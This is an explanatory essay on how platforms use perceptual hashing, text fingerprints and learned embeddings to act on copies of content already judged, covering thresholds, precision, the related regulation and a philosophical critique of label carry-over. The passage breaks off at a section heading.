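# Enforcement by similarity and its errors, from content moderation to AI monitors

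## How platforms act on copies of content they have already judged

Hash matching finds copies of content that someone has already judged. An online platform stores a short fingerprint (a hash) of an image, video or recording, computes the same kind of fingerprint for each later upload, and compares the two. If they are identical or close enough, the platform treats the new item as it treated the old one. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) that Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find child sexual abuse material. PhotoDNA is probably one of the oldest such systems for pictures. Platforms now also use hash matching against terrorist propaganda, intimate pictures posted without consent, and unlicensed music and film.

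A fingerprint records roughly what an item looks or sounds like. Most problems with matching arise because the reason for acting against an item may be something the fingerprint doesn't record, such as whether the person in a picture agreed to its publication.

### From one review to automatic action

Suppose a man posts an intimate picture of his former partner and she reports it. A moderator reviews the picture, decides that it is intimate image abuse and takes it down. Software then computes a fingerprint of the picture and stores it in a bank, a database of such fingerprints. The bank also stores the moderator's judgement, called a label, and an instruction about what to do with copies. The picture is now a reference item, which is a picture the platform has already judged and compares new ones against.

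A month later another account uploads the same picture, smaller and at lower quality. The platform computes the upload's fingerprint and measures its distance from the fingerprints in the bank. The operator has set a threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match, and this upload falls within it. The platform then carries out the instruction and removes the picture without anyone reviewing it again. Meta (2022) named its free tool for this work Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, which describes the steps after the moderator's decision fairly well.

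The British regulator Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) distinguish verified hashes from unverified ones. A hash is verified if someone had determined that the picture was abuse by the time its hash entered the database. Victims add hashes to the leading database, StopNCII, themselves, so it may hold hashes of pictures that no moderator has judged. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should have a person review the upload. It may take down later matches, and any match to a verified hash, without review if it has enough confidence in the technology. Moderators should still check an "appropriate proportion" of what the system finds. SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* gives 30 September 2026 as the date by which platforms should have such measures in place.

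The duty is spreading to other material. On 16 November 2026 the British government announced codes that require pornography sites to match uploads against databases of known child sexual abuse material, and other platforms to do the same for terrorist content. In the announcement, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport presents a platform's ability to remove a match "without anyone having to see it first" as an advantage.

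Removing copies is only one of the actions a platform can attach to a bank. Under the November codes, services should also ban people who share child sexual abuse material and stop them from coming back. If a bank holds claims that fact-checkers have rated false, the platform can put a warning on each copy and leave it up. Copyright matches often have financial consequences. In Meta's Rights Manager, rights holders upload reference files of their own videos, in effect labelling the videos as theirs. Meta's *How we protect intellectual property (IP) rights* lists what rights holders may do about a match, which is to block the video, claim the available advertising earnings, monitor it or report it.

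### Copies, near-copies and things nobody has seen

Platforms use three techniques that are easy to run together.

Exact matching relies on cryptographic hashes. Changing one pixel of a photograph changes its hash completely, so files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Exact matching finds a propaganda video that a supporter downloads and reposts unaltered, but misses the same video once somebody has saved it in another format.

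Similarity matching relies on perceptual hashes, which are designed to give close values to items that look or sound alike. A perceptual hash will usually still match a video after a change of format, a small loss of quality or the addition of a small logo. But it can also match unrelated items or miss altered copies, and Ofcom knows of no perceptual hash function that avoids these errors. Ofcom still recommends perceptual matching for intimate images. It accepts exact matching only for video, and only when a platform's set of hashes does not allow perceptual matching.

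Classification, unlike matching, needs no reference item. A developer trains a program on many labelled examples until it can estimate whether a new photograph contains nudity or a weapon. In *Do You See What I See?*, Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) distinguish matching, which recognises content already on file, from prediction, which estimates what unfamiliar content is. Matching misses a newly made picture, however vile, because no bank holds its fingerprint. This limit matters more now that generative AI tools are, according to Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), adding to the number of intimate images posted without consent.

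### Counting mistakes

A false positive is an item that the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is one that it should flag but misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that the system was right to flag, and recall is the share of items it should flag that it does flag. Suppose people upload 2,000 copies of banned pictures in a day, and the system flags 1,000 uploads, of which 950 are such copies. Precision is 950/1,000, or 95%. Recall is 950/2,000, or 47.5%. A looser threshold would catch more of the 1,050 missed copies but would normally flag more innocent uploads too. Ofcom lets each platform choose the balance, but wants it to record in writing how it did so and to review the balance at least every six months.

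Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either number. Shenkman and colleagues point out that terrorist propaganda is so rare among uploads that a program that labelled everything harmless could be right 99.9% of the time. Companies have therefore begun to report precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 refers to data on "enforcement precision" that the company began to publish the year before.

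Engineers who test a matching system usually count a false positive only when the system matches two different pictures, and Shenkman and colleagues use the term that way when they discuss hashing. By that definition, a system that finds ten seconds of a banned video inside a news report has made no error. A moderator who thinks the report should stay up would call the match a false positive. A system can therefore have a tiny error rate by the engineers' definition and a high one by the moderator's, so anyone who quotes a precision figure should say which definition it uses.

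### Why platforms do it anyway

Platforms act on copies mainly because users post the same content repeatedly. Pinterest, where users save images as "Pins", classifies its removals as manual, automated or hybrid. In a hybrid removal, a team member decides that one Pin breaks the rules and software extends the decision to matching Pins, according to Pinterest's *California AB-587 Terms of Service Report*. Pinterest's *Transparency report* lists 157,489,889 Pins removed for adult sexual content and nudity in the last quarter of 2025. These Pins showed 1,990,554 distinct images, an average of about 79 Pins per image. More than 99% of the removals were hybrid.

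Matching suits Pinterest because the site is for saving other people's images, but the number of removals per image varies widely with the type of content. For civic misinformation in the same quarter, 101 images led to 144,699 removals, over 1,400 per image. For conspiracy theories, 785 images led to only 1,911 removals, and people made 64% of those by hand.

Pinterest's figures for climate misinformation come closer to a before-and-after comparison. In the first quarter of 2023, Pinterest removed 136 Pins showing 126 images under that policy, 98% of them manually. In the last quarter of 2025, it removed 40,684 Pins, about 300 times as many, but they showed only 76 images. It removed more than 99% of those Pins by the hybrid route. News events also affect these numbers, but Pinterest attributes the late-2025 rise partly to a greater number of matches.

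In early 2023, 68% of the removed climate Pins had reached more than 100 users before they came down; in late 2025, 95% came down before anyone had seen them. This is partly because a sweep for copies picks up many obscure Pins that few people would ever have opened. But a system that checks uploads as they arrive can also act before anyone sees them, unlike one that waits for user reports. The British draft code calls for checking items before users can encounter them, or as soon as practicable afterwards.

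The volume of child sexual abuse material is too large for any team to review unaided. American companies report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which counted 61.8 million images, videos and other files in the reports it received from online services in 2025. That total includes everything the companies reported, whether or not they found it by matching. At Pinterest, though, the 91,156 Pins that the company reported in the last quarter of that year came from only 1,807 images. The supply of reference items is also growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that assesses such material, added 317,101 new images and videos to its list of hashes during the year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

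Matching spares moderators from viewing the same material repeatedly. A moderator who judges an abuse image once need not look at the next fifty copies. The people in the pictures probably benefit more. Ofcom lists the struggle to get content removed and the fear that it will resurface among the harms of intimate image abuse, and without matching, victims have to find and report each reappearance themselves. Matching also provides a consistency that human review lacks. Two moderators may disagree about the same borderline picture, or one moderator may judge it differently on different days, but identical files always produce identical fingerprints and so match the same entry in the bank.

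None of these figures measures how many of the removals were right. Users filed 347,664 appeals over Pins removed as adult content in the last quarter of 2025, and Pinterest reversed 84,902 decisions, about 24%. That is roughly one reversal for every 1,850 Pins removed that quarter. The actual error rate could be far from both numbers, because people appeal the removals they think are wrong, many owners of an old saved Pin will never notice that it has gone, and Pinterest grants some appeals just to give the user another chance.

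### Four ways a label reaches the wrong item

Wrong removals have different causes, which need different fixes. The deciding feature is the property that makes a label correct. It includes the lack of consent for intimate image abuse, and is the lack of a licence for a pirated film. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False match | A person would not call the two items the same, but their fingerprints fall within the threshold | A hiker's photograph of sand dunes vanishes because its fingerprint lies close to that of a banned nude |
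| Label error | The match is correct, but the reviewer misjudged the reference item | A reviewer files a breast-screening leaflet under pornography, and every clinic that posts the leaflet loses it |
| Context error | The match and the original label are both correct, but the new item lacks the deciding feature | A broadcaster shows part of a banned recruitment video in its report on the trial of the men who made it |
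| Original treated as the copy | The system takes the source of a work for someone copying it | A guitarist uploads her own song, and the advertising money goes to a distributor that had registered it as its own |

Label errors occur in practice. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that one of the company's banks contained a harmless cartoon about police violence in Colombia.

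The last row overlaps with the others because it describes who gets hurt, whatever the cause. The guitarist lost her money through a wrong ownership record. A pianist could lose hers through a false match, if her own recording of a Bach prelude sounds close enough to a record company's. A photographer's picture could enter a bank as stolen because a reviewer believed a malicious complaint, which is a label error. A change in context can also cause harm. A woman might add the fingerprint of an intimate picture of herself to a database after an ex-partner spread it, then decide years later to publish the picture herself. The match would be correct, and so was the original label, but she now consents to the picture being shared.

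A stricter threshold will fix the error with the hiker's dunes, but the leaflet will keep matching until someone deletes its entry from the bank. Ofcom drafted its rules with this difference in mind. When a moderator finds a perceptual match innocent, the finding counts against the bank entry only if the platform reasonably believes that the two hashes match exactly. Otherwise, the upload's hash may just be close to that of an entry that belongs in the bank. But the rule makes no separate provision for context. Read literally, it would have the platform respond to the woman's own, consensual post by deleting its hash from the bank, and the ex-partner's copies could then be posted again.

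## What a fingerprint keeps and what it throws away

A phone photograph takes up a few million bytes, but its fingerprint can take up just eight, so the designer has to choose what to record. When people repost a picture, they may shrink it, compress it or add a logo in the corner. Designers usually keep the features that survive these changes and discard the others.

### Broad patches of light and dark

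pHash is probably the best-known perceptual hash without a commercial background, according to Ofcom. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, describe the version they used to remove duplicates from a huge collection of pictures for training image generators. The program turns a picture grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 cells. If the original was 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, each cell stands in for about 11,700 pixels.

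The program then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 1,024 brightness values as a sum of 1,024 wave patterns. Apart from a scaling factor, the strength of each pattern is

F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) · cos(π(2x + 1)u / 64) · cos(π(2y + 1)v / 64)

where f(x, y) is the brightness of the cell in column x and row y (counting from 0), the sum runs over all the cells, and u and v are the numbers of half-waves across and down the picture. F(1, 0) compares the left side of the picture with the right. Hair, print and film grain affect mainly the patterns with high u and v.

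pHash keeps the 64 patterns for which u and v both lie between 0 and 7, and drops the other 960. It finds the median of the 64 strengths and writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others. The resulting 64 bits describe the broad layout of light and dark. They contain no colour and almost no detail. They don't record contrast either: if someone doubles it, all the strengths double and so does the median, so every bit stays the same.

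Implementations of pHash vary. Ofcom describes one that blurs the picture first, skips the lowest row and column of patterns, and compares with the average instead of the median. Two companies that both use pHash may therefore be unable to compare their fingerprints.

To compare two fingerprints, a program counts the positions at which they differ, which is their Hamming distance. Take two short ones:

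10110010
10010110

They differ in the third and sixth positions, so the distance is 2. They match at a threshold of 2 but not at a threshold of 1.

PDQ is Facebook's hash for photographs, and StopNCII uses it for the intimate pictures that victims register. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) says that PDQ "owes much inspiration to pHash". PDQ uses a larger grid than pHash, 64 by 64, and keeps a 16 by 16 block of low frequencies, so its fingerprint has 256 bits and captures somewhat finer structure. PDQ also computes a quality score, which flags pictures with few features, such as those that are mostly plain background. Ofcom notes that such pictures are more likely to match others by accident.

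These hashes work very well after some edits and fail completely after others. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, altered 2,000 product photographs in dozens of ways and searched for the originals in a registry of 98,985 images. Compression, rescaling and changes of brightness had little effect on most methods. But when they cropped a picture to the middle 70% of its width and height, PDQ never ranked the original first. A rotation of 15 degrees had the same effect. Both edits move the light and dark patches relative to the frame, and the wave patterns are fixed to the frame. Flips and quarter-turns are easier to handle, because a program can hash all eight orientations of an upload and look up each one. No perceptual hash in the test found the original when the picture was pasted at half size onto another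 photograph.

A hash keeps enough of an image's layout to allow some kinds of misuse. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed recognisable images from PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash fingerprints. But a hash doesn't keep enough to convert a bank from one hash function to another. Ofcom knows of no way to do that without the original files, which the operator may not have and in some cases cannot legally hold. A platform that wants a better fingerprint may have to rebuild its bank from scratch.

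### Unrelated pictures one bit apart

If the 64 bits of a pHash behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 of them. The chance that they differed in at most one bit would be 65 in 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 280 quadrillion. Aubin and colleagues built MONET from a merged pool of 121 million images, which makes roughly 7 quadrillion pairs, so no unrelated pair should come that close.

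Unrelated pictures with matching fingerprints turned up in clusters. One cluster consisted of pictures with horizontal stripes. Another contained a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a uniform background. A third contained a pill icon, a shoe and an SD card, all centred on white. Photographs aren't random, because people put the subject in the middle and leave the background plain. Once the program has shrunk each picture to 32 by 32 cells, a shoe and an SD card are both a darkish patch on white.

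A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because the unrelated pictures were closer together than some true copies. The same paper shows copies at distances of 2 and 4, where somebody had saved the picture again with slightly different compression, resolution or colour. To exclude every cluster at distance 1, an operator would have to accept only identical hashes and would lose those copies.

Aubin and colleagues show the clusters as examples and give no error rate, so it is unclear how many of the 21.6 million images they removed with pHash were really distinct. To address the false matches, they added a second pass with a neural network called SSCD, which can find the cropped and flipped copies that pHash misses, so that pHash only had to catch nearly exact copies. The second pass ran on the images left after the first, so it could find more duplicates but couldn't restore images that pHash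 had wrongly removed, such as a shoe matched to an SD card.

### Shared phrases

People also alter texts by reposting an article under a new headline, adding a comment at the top or leaving out a paragraph. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder devised in the 1990s to find duplicate web pages, handles these changes by measuring how many phrases two texts share.

A program first cuts each text into overlapping sequences of words, for example three words long. "The clinic will open on Monday morning" yields five sequences, from "the clinic will" to "on Monday morning". "The clinic will not open on Monday morning" yields six, three of which also occur in the first sentence. The Jaccard similarity of the two sentences is the number of shared sequences divided by the total number of distinct sequences, which here is 3/8, or 0.375.

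Storing all the sequences would take more room than the text itself. MinHash instead gives every possible sequence an effectively random number and stores only the smallest number that occurs in each text. Every sequence in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two stored numbers match exactly when the sequence with the smallest number occurs in both texts. The probability of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. The program repeats the procedure with perhaps 128 different numberings and uses the proportion of matches as its estimate of the similarity.

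One "not" had a large effect on that short sentence, but it has little effect on a longer text. In a 300-word article whose sequences are all different, it breaks two of the 298 sequences and adds three new ones, so the similarity is 296/301, or 0.983. With 128 numberings, there is even a 12% chance that the article and the altered version get identical fingerprints. To catch the article under a new headline, an operator has to set a threshold that also matches the version with the added "not".

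SimHash, which Moses Charikar introduced in 2002, produces a string of bits that can be compared by Hamming distance. Each word in the text gets a random-looking string of bits, and each bit of the SimHash is the most common bit in that position across the words. If "clinic" has the string 1011, "opens" has 1100 and "Monday" has 0110, the most common bit is 1 in the first three positions and 0 in the fourth, so the SimHash is 1110.

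Geometrically, SimHash treats each text as an arrow in a space with one axis for every word, pointing further along an axis the more often that word occurs. The probability that two texts differ in any given bit is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. If a text consists of 300 different words, adding another turns the arrow by about 3.3 degrees, which flips 1.2 of 64 bits on average. Voting on single words also loses their order, so "The court cleared the minister and convicted the editor" has the same SimHash as "The court cleared the editor and convicted the minister".

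A fingerprint that sums up a whole item is also poor at recognising short excerpts, as Kazempourradi and colleagues found with sound recordings. An audio code that condenses the whole file into a single SimHash recognised a five-second excerpt from a 30-second track in 10% of cases. Chromaprint, from which that code is computed, keeps a series of small fingerprints along the recording and recognised the excerpt every time. A platform that wants to find banned material inside longer recordings therefore has good reason to keep a series of fingerprints, but it will then also find the excerpts that critics and reporters quote.

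### Fingerprints that a network learns

None of these methods would connect the captions "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe", which share only the word "are". Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) gives them as examples of the same claim in different words. To link them, a program needs embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each item. Developers train the network on pairs of items that should count as alike, adjusting it until such pairs get similar numbers.

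The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. A program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and none of them has a name like "consent" or "irony" that a moderator could check.

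The pairs of pictures used to train an embedding determine which differences it ignores. SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) was trained on pictures and altered versions of them, with its developers aiming to give an original and its altered version nearly the same 512 numbers, and different pictures clearly different ones. As a result, it handles the crops, flips, colour shifts and added watermarks that defeat pHash. In MONET, it removed another 5.22 million images. Aubin and colleagues treated two pictures as duplicates if their cosine similarity was at least 0.75. SSCD's developers report 90% precision at that threshold on a standard benchmark.

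General-purpose embeddings such as DINOv2 are built to represent what a picture shows, not to recognise copies. The table gives some of the results from Kazempourradi and colleagues. In its last column, a copy counts as found only if the right original ranked first and the match passed a threshold that allows about one false match in ten million comparisons.

| Fingerprint | Size in bits | Right original ranked first | Found at the strict threshold |
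|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 64 | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| PDQ | 256 | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| DINOv2-S, signs only | 256 | 83.2% | 51.9% |
| DINOv2-S | 12,288 | 87.7% | 61.2% |
| SSCD | 16,384 | 92.9% | 71.2% |

These averages depend on the mix of edits, and the hashes would score higher on a test with fewer crops and rotations. The third row applies Charikar's geometry to an embedding. The program draws 256 random directions and records only whether the embedding points along or against each one. This shrinks the fingerprint to a forty-eighth of its size and lowers the result in the last column by about nine percentage points. Apple's NeuralHash turns embeddings into bits in a similar way.

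The catalogue also contained recoloured or remounted versions of some registered photographs, under other listings. The learned detectors matched these to the registered picture more often than the hashes did. SSCD matched them in 139 of 216 trials, DINOv2-S in 96, PDQ in 31 and pHash in 3. These matches would be errors for a service that attaches each picture to its own seller, but a service that hunts for pirated product photographs would want most of them.

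### Where to put the threshold

How much an operator gains or loses by loosening the threshold depends on what lies near the line.

Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, looked for duplicates among about 565,000 3D medical scans from 1,034 public datasets. Their hash is simpler than pHash. It shrinks each scan to a 16 by 16 by 16 cube of cells and records whether each cell is brighter than the median, which gives 4,096 bits. They counted two scans as duplicates if their hashes differed in at most 100 bits, or about 2.4%.

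Then they checked 5,000 pairs by hand, each a scan and the closest other scan the search had returned. Of the 1,000 pairs the system had flagged, 989 (99%) were true duplicates. Of the 4,000 it had not flagged, 3,026 (76%) were distinct, and the other 974 were duplicates it had missed. Many of the missed duplicates were different reconstructions of the same scan, or the same scan at different phases of the contrast agent, so the count also depends on how broadly one defines a duplicate.

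We can't calculate the share of all duplicates the system finds from these figures, because the researchers chose how many pairs to draw from each side of the threshold. The 76% also applies to each scan's nearest neighbour, where missed duplicates are most likely. Two unflagged scans picked at random would almost certainly be distinct. The full count is better evidence of what the hash missed. Hashing at this threshold found 56,051 duplicate pairs, and the team found another 62,436 by adjusting the method to particular datasets and by tracing by hand which datasets had borrowed from which.

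Kirchhoff and colleagues chose a strict threshold because they wanted every reported duplicate to be reliable and would accept an undercount. An operator who screens for abuse images and has moderators check each match might choose a looser one. Neither could tell from the distance which of two scans came first, since the distance is the same from A to B as from B to A.

False matches also become more likely as the bank grows. If a bank holds N items and an innocent upload has a probability p of matching each one, the expected number of false matches is N × p. With ten million items and a false-match rate of one in ten million, each innocent upload produces one false match on average. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that a bank of that size needs a rate of one in a billion to keep the chance of a false match below 1% per upload. Their test was too small to measure rates that low.

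The most damaging false matches in the researchers' catalogue came from pictures that really were alike, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones or the same ring with another stone. The researchers had removed most of these look-alikes for the main test. When they put them back and tightened the thresholds so that only 1% of searches for unregistered products produced a match, SSCD found 23.6% of altered copies instead of 72.5%, and PDQ found 21.4% instead of 49.5%. SSCD is far more sophisticated than PDQ, but its lead shrank from 23 percentage points to 2.2.

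A second check lined up small details of the two pictures and counted how many agreed. For DINOv2-S, eliminating every false match in the calibration set meant requiring 278 agreeing details, and only 20.6% of the altered copies then passed. Two phone cases with the same artwork also agree in their details. A threshold works when copies are more alike than items that deserve different treatment, which was often not the case in this catalogue.

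### One changed word

Facebook met the same difficulty with rumours about COVID-19. In April 2020 it put warning labels on about 50 million posts based on roughly 7,500 articles by fact-checkers, or more than 6,000 posts per article. According to Facebook's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020), a neural network called SimSearchNet helped by finding near-exact copies of images that fact-checkers had rated false. The company ran it on every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, billions a day. Facebook reports that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning label did not go on to view the post.

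The SimSearchNet announcement shows a false picture and a screenshot of it, which the system should treat as the same. TheWrap describes the picture as claiming that COVID-19 had been found in toilet paper. The announcement also shows a third picture, "very similar to the ones above", whose banner "doesn't contain misinformation about the virus". One short word can turn such a banner into a denial, and that word would disappear on pHash's 32 by 32 grid.

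Learned detectors can also miss differences between images that share a layout. In MONET, SSCD gave a similarity of 0.91 to two quotation cards with the same portrait but different words, and 0.92 to two bar charts that shared only a template, both far above the threshold of 0.75. pHash correctly put the charts far apart, at 20 bits, but it put the cards only 4 bits apart. Aubin and colleagues inspected random pairs above the threshold and found them consistently to be near-duplicates, so the problem may be rare in their collection as a whole. It would be more common on a platform where people argue by posting quotation cards. A detector that must recognise a picture after someone has written across it will tend to give writing little weight.

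Text embeddings are supposed to capture meaning, but they may not separate a sentence from its denial, since the two are about the same subject and share nearly all their words. NevIR, a 2023 benchmark by Orion Weller, Dawn Lawrie and Benjamin Van Durme, tests how search systems handle negation. Each test has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two queries, each of which fits one of the documents. A system passes if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Most systems did no better than that, and some did worse. A system that does not register the negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries, which fails the test.

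Coen van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer systems in 2025. Large language models that read the query together with a list of candidate documents did best, though still not as well as people. Training on NevIR did not reliably improve systems' scores on a second benchmark, made up of queries that exclude something. NegBench, another 2025 benchmark, showed the same weakness in networks that embed pictures and captions together. These networks often did no better than chance when a caption contained a negation.

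The better systems in these tests read both texts at once. A bank alone can't do that because it holds fingerprints computed separately and in advance, which is also why it can check billions of uploads. An operator can combine the two methods by using fingerprints to find a few likely matches, then having a slower model read the upload beside each matching reference item. Stronger language models make the second step more reliable, but only for uploads that the first step flags.

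By November 2020, Facebook had replaced SimSearchNet with SimSearchNet++, which uses text recognition to verify matches between pictures that contain writing. This can work well for short banners. Suppose two pictures are identical except that one reads "COVID-19 is found in toilet paper" and the other "COVID-19 is not found in toilet paper". Under the measure that MinHash uses, applied to three-word sequences, the similarity between the two texts is only 2/7, or 0.29. Aubin and colleagues had no text check and name text recognition as a direction for future work.

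Facebook says the new system finds more of the true copies and keeps "extremely high precision", but gives no figure for that precision. The Columbia Journalism Review looked for missed copies over five days in 2020. It found more than 1,100 posts on Facebook and Instagram that repeated claims the company's fact-checking partners had debunked. Fewer than half were labelled, and some of the unlabelled posts differed only slightly from the ones fact-checkers had examined.

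## Why looking alike is not the same as deserving the same label

Even if Facebook's text check could always tell a false banner from its denial, the system would still put a warning on a doctor's post that shows the false banner to refute it. The match is correct, because the picture in her post is the one fact-checkers rated false. Better matching would therefore not remove the warning, even if the warning is out of place.

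When a platform acts on a match without review, it relies on an argument of this form:

1. The reference item deserves label L.
2. The new upload resembles the reference item.
3. Items that resemble each other in this way share whatever makes L correct.
4. Therefore the new upload deserves L.

A moderator vouches for the first line, and the software checks the second. Nothing in the process checks the third, which might be called the carry-over premise because it carries the label from one item to the other. The argument is valid, so if the moderator and the software are both right and the conclusion is still false, the carry-over premise must be false.

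Computer scientists ran into this premise in the 1980s, when they wanted programs to reason by analogy. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, compare two 1982 Mustang hatchbacks with the same trim and engine. If one is worth about $3,500, the other probably is too. If one is red, that tells us nothing about the colour of the other. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, so the amount of similarity can't be what makes one argument good and the other bad. The difference lies in something we already know about cars, which is that make, model, engine, year and condition fix the price but not the paint. Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a determination rule, and one way they write it is

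F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y)

If two cars agree on the facts in F, they have the same price, G. For a platform, F is what the fingerprint records and G is the correct label. Under the rule, either every copy of an item deserves the label L or none does. People can know such a rule without knowing the answer in any particular case, so it's useful to inspect an example. A moderator who reviews one copy learns the correct label for 50,000 others only if the rule holds.

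Finding a better sense of "resembles" would not repair the premise, for reasons the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). In his example, two glasses hold a colourless liquid and a third holds a bright red one. The colourless two look most alike, but one holds water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red one holds water with vegetable dye. A thirsty person who grouped them by colour would put the acid with the water. Calling two things similar is incomplete until you say in what respect, and once you have said that, the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, saying that two liquids are similar in being safe to drink means only that both are safe to drink.

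So the platform can define "resembles" in two ways, but neither lets software establish that the upload deserves the reference item's label. If "resembles" means "has a fingerprint within the threshold", software can check whether the upload resembles the reference item, but the premise that the label carries over may be false. If it means "also lacks the subject's consent", that premise is trivially true, but a fingerprint can't show whether the subject consented.

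### Where the deciding feature lies

Enforcement by similarity assumes that things that look alike deserve the same label. How badly that assumption fails depends on the deciding feature, which is the property that makes the label correct, and on where someone would have to look for it.

| Label | Deciding feature | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| False health claim | The banner reads "is" where a true one reads "is not" | Fine detail in the picture |
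| Terrorist propaganda | The uploader is promoting the attack | The caption, the speaker, the rest of the account |
| Intimate image abuse | The person in the picture did not agree to its publication | That person's consent |
| Pirated film | The uploader has no licence | A contract or a register of owners |
| Fraudulent login page | The page sits at an address the bank doesn't own | The web address and the bank's records |

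A sharper fingerprint, or a program that reads text, can help detect the missing "not" in the banner. To identify propaganda, a program would have to read the post around the video. For the last three labels, even examining every pixel and every word of the post might not be enough. That's why copyright systems such as YouTube's Content ID depend on claims that rights holders file.

The philosopher Arthur Danto built much of his theory of art on objects that look alike but deserve different labels. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Box*, exhibited in 1964, looked much like the cartons James Harvey had designed for shipping Brillo pads. Warhol's boxes were art and Harvey's, in Danto's view, weren't. Danto (2008), in *Ontology, Criticism, and the Riddle of Art Versus Non-Art*, concludes that the differences between such objects are "all invisible". Danto (1974), in *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace*,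 considers an objection he attributes to Goodman, that no two objects are ever perfectly alike and a trained eye will eventually find a difference. He imagines a centrifuge that happens to fling paint into the likeness of Rembrandt's *The Polish Rider*. An expert might notice something odd about a hoof, but the canvas lacks meaning because of how the paint got there.

Licensed and pirated copies of a film may differ slightly in how they are compressed. A machine could learn to detect that difference, but the license is what makes one copy legal. A broadcaster's logo in the corner of an attack video is better evidence because it suggests a news report, but anyone can add a logo.

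The carry-over premise fails when the deciding feature can vary from one copy of an item to the next. A feature outside the item doesn't always vary in this way. Suppose a picture shows someone who could be 17 or 19. The answer may lie in a birth certificate, which no fingerprint records, but it's the same for every copy of the picture, so a reviewer who gets it right once has got it right for all of them.

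Child sexual abuse images come close to satisfying the premise because what makes such a picture abusive is almost entirely in the picture, and it stays there when another account posts it. A caption that condemns the abuse doesn't make the post acceptable, because each additional person seeing the picture adds to the harm to the child. No licence or permission could make it acceptable either. Police officers and the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts have good reasons to handle these images, but little reason to post them on a public platform. Classifiers have real difficulty with a parent's innocent photograph of a child in the bath, but a matcher won't normally flag it unless someone has put it in the bank.

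Uploads of the same attack footage can deserve different labels. A supporter posts the gunman's video with a slogan, a television station shows twenty seconds of it, a survivor posts a clip to ask why the police took so long, and a human rights group keeps the full video as evidence. All of these uploads contain frames from the same video, but the feature that decides the label changes with each uploader.

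A platform can make the premise true by changing the label. If it bans all showings of the footage, whatever their purpose, the feature that decides the label is in the video itself, so every copy has it. The platform would still remove news reports, but its rules would now require that. It could also choose an action that suits every copy. A screen that warns of graphic violence is probably as appropriate on the news report as on the supporter's post, so the platform could apply it to all matches automatically and leave removal to moderators.

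### A ceiling on precision

To see what a false carry-over premise costs, give the platform ideal conditions. The moderator judged the reference item correctly, and the matcher finds every copy and nothing else. The system is then right to flag an upload only if that particular copy has the deciding feature, so

precision = flagged copies with the deciding feature / all flagged copies

Suppose people upload 1,000 copies of an attack video in a week, and 300 of them are in news reports or posts that condemn the attack. If a matcher flags all 1,000 copies and nothing else, its precision at finding violations is 700/1,000, or 70%. A better matcher can't raise that figure, because this one already makes no matching errors.

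If the matcher also flags 50 unrelated videos, precision falls to 700/1,050, or 66.7%. An engineer who counts only matching errors would report 1,000/1,050, or 95.2%, for the same system. If the moderator had misjudged the reference item and no copy deserved the label, precision would be zero, but the engineer would still report 95.2%.

The ceiling on precision can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose supporters post 900 of the first 1,000 copies in the hours after the attack, and broadcasters post 900 of the next 1,000 when the trial opens a year later. Precision falls from 90% to 10% with the same bank entry and threshold. A platform that measured precision only in the first week would miss the drop.

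A stricter threshold can sometimes seem to raise precision above the ceiling, because news reports may alter the footage more than supporters do, by trimming it or putting a presenter beside it. Suppose the stricter threshold excludes 200 of the 300 legitimate posts and only 100 of the other 700. Precision rises to 600/700, or 85.7%. But the operator is only using the amount of editing as a stand-in for purpose, and supporters can edit the footage too.

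A premise can be useful even if it has exceptions. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) extends the theory of determination rules to probabilistic reasoning, with a statistical counterpart called "uniformity". A platform that sends its matches to a moderator needs only the weak statistical premise that a copy of a banned item is more likely than a random upload to deserve the label. In the case of the attack video, a moderator who reviews the 1,000 matches will find 700 that should come down, whereas 1,000 random uploads might not contain one. The exceptions matter much more when the platform removes matches automatically, because then nobody reviews the 300 that should stay up.

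### Small edits add up

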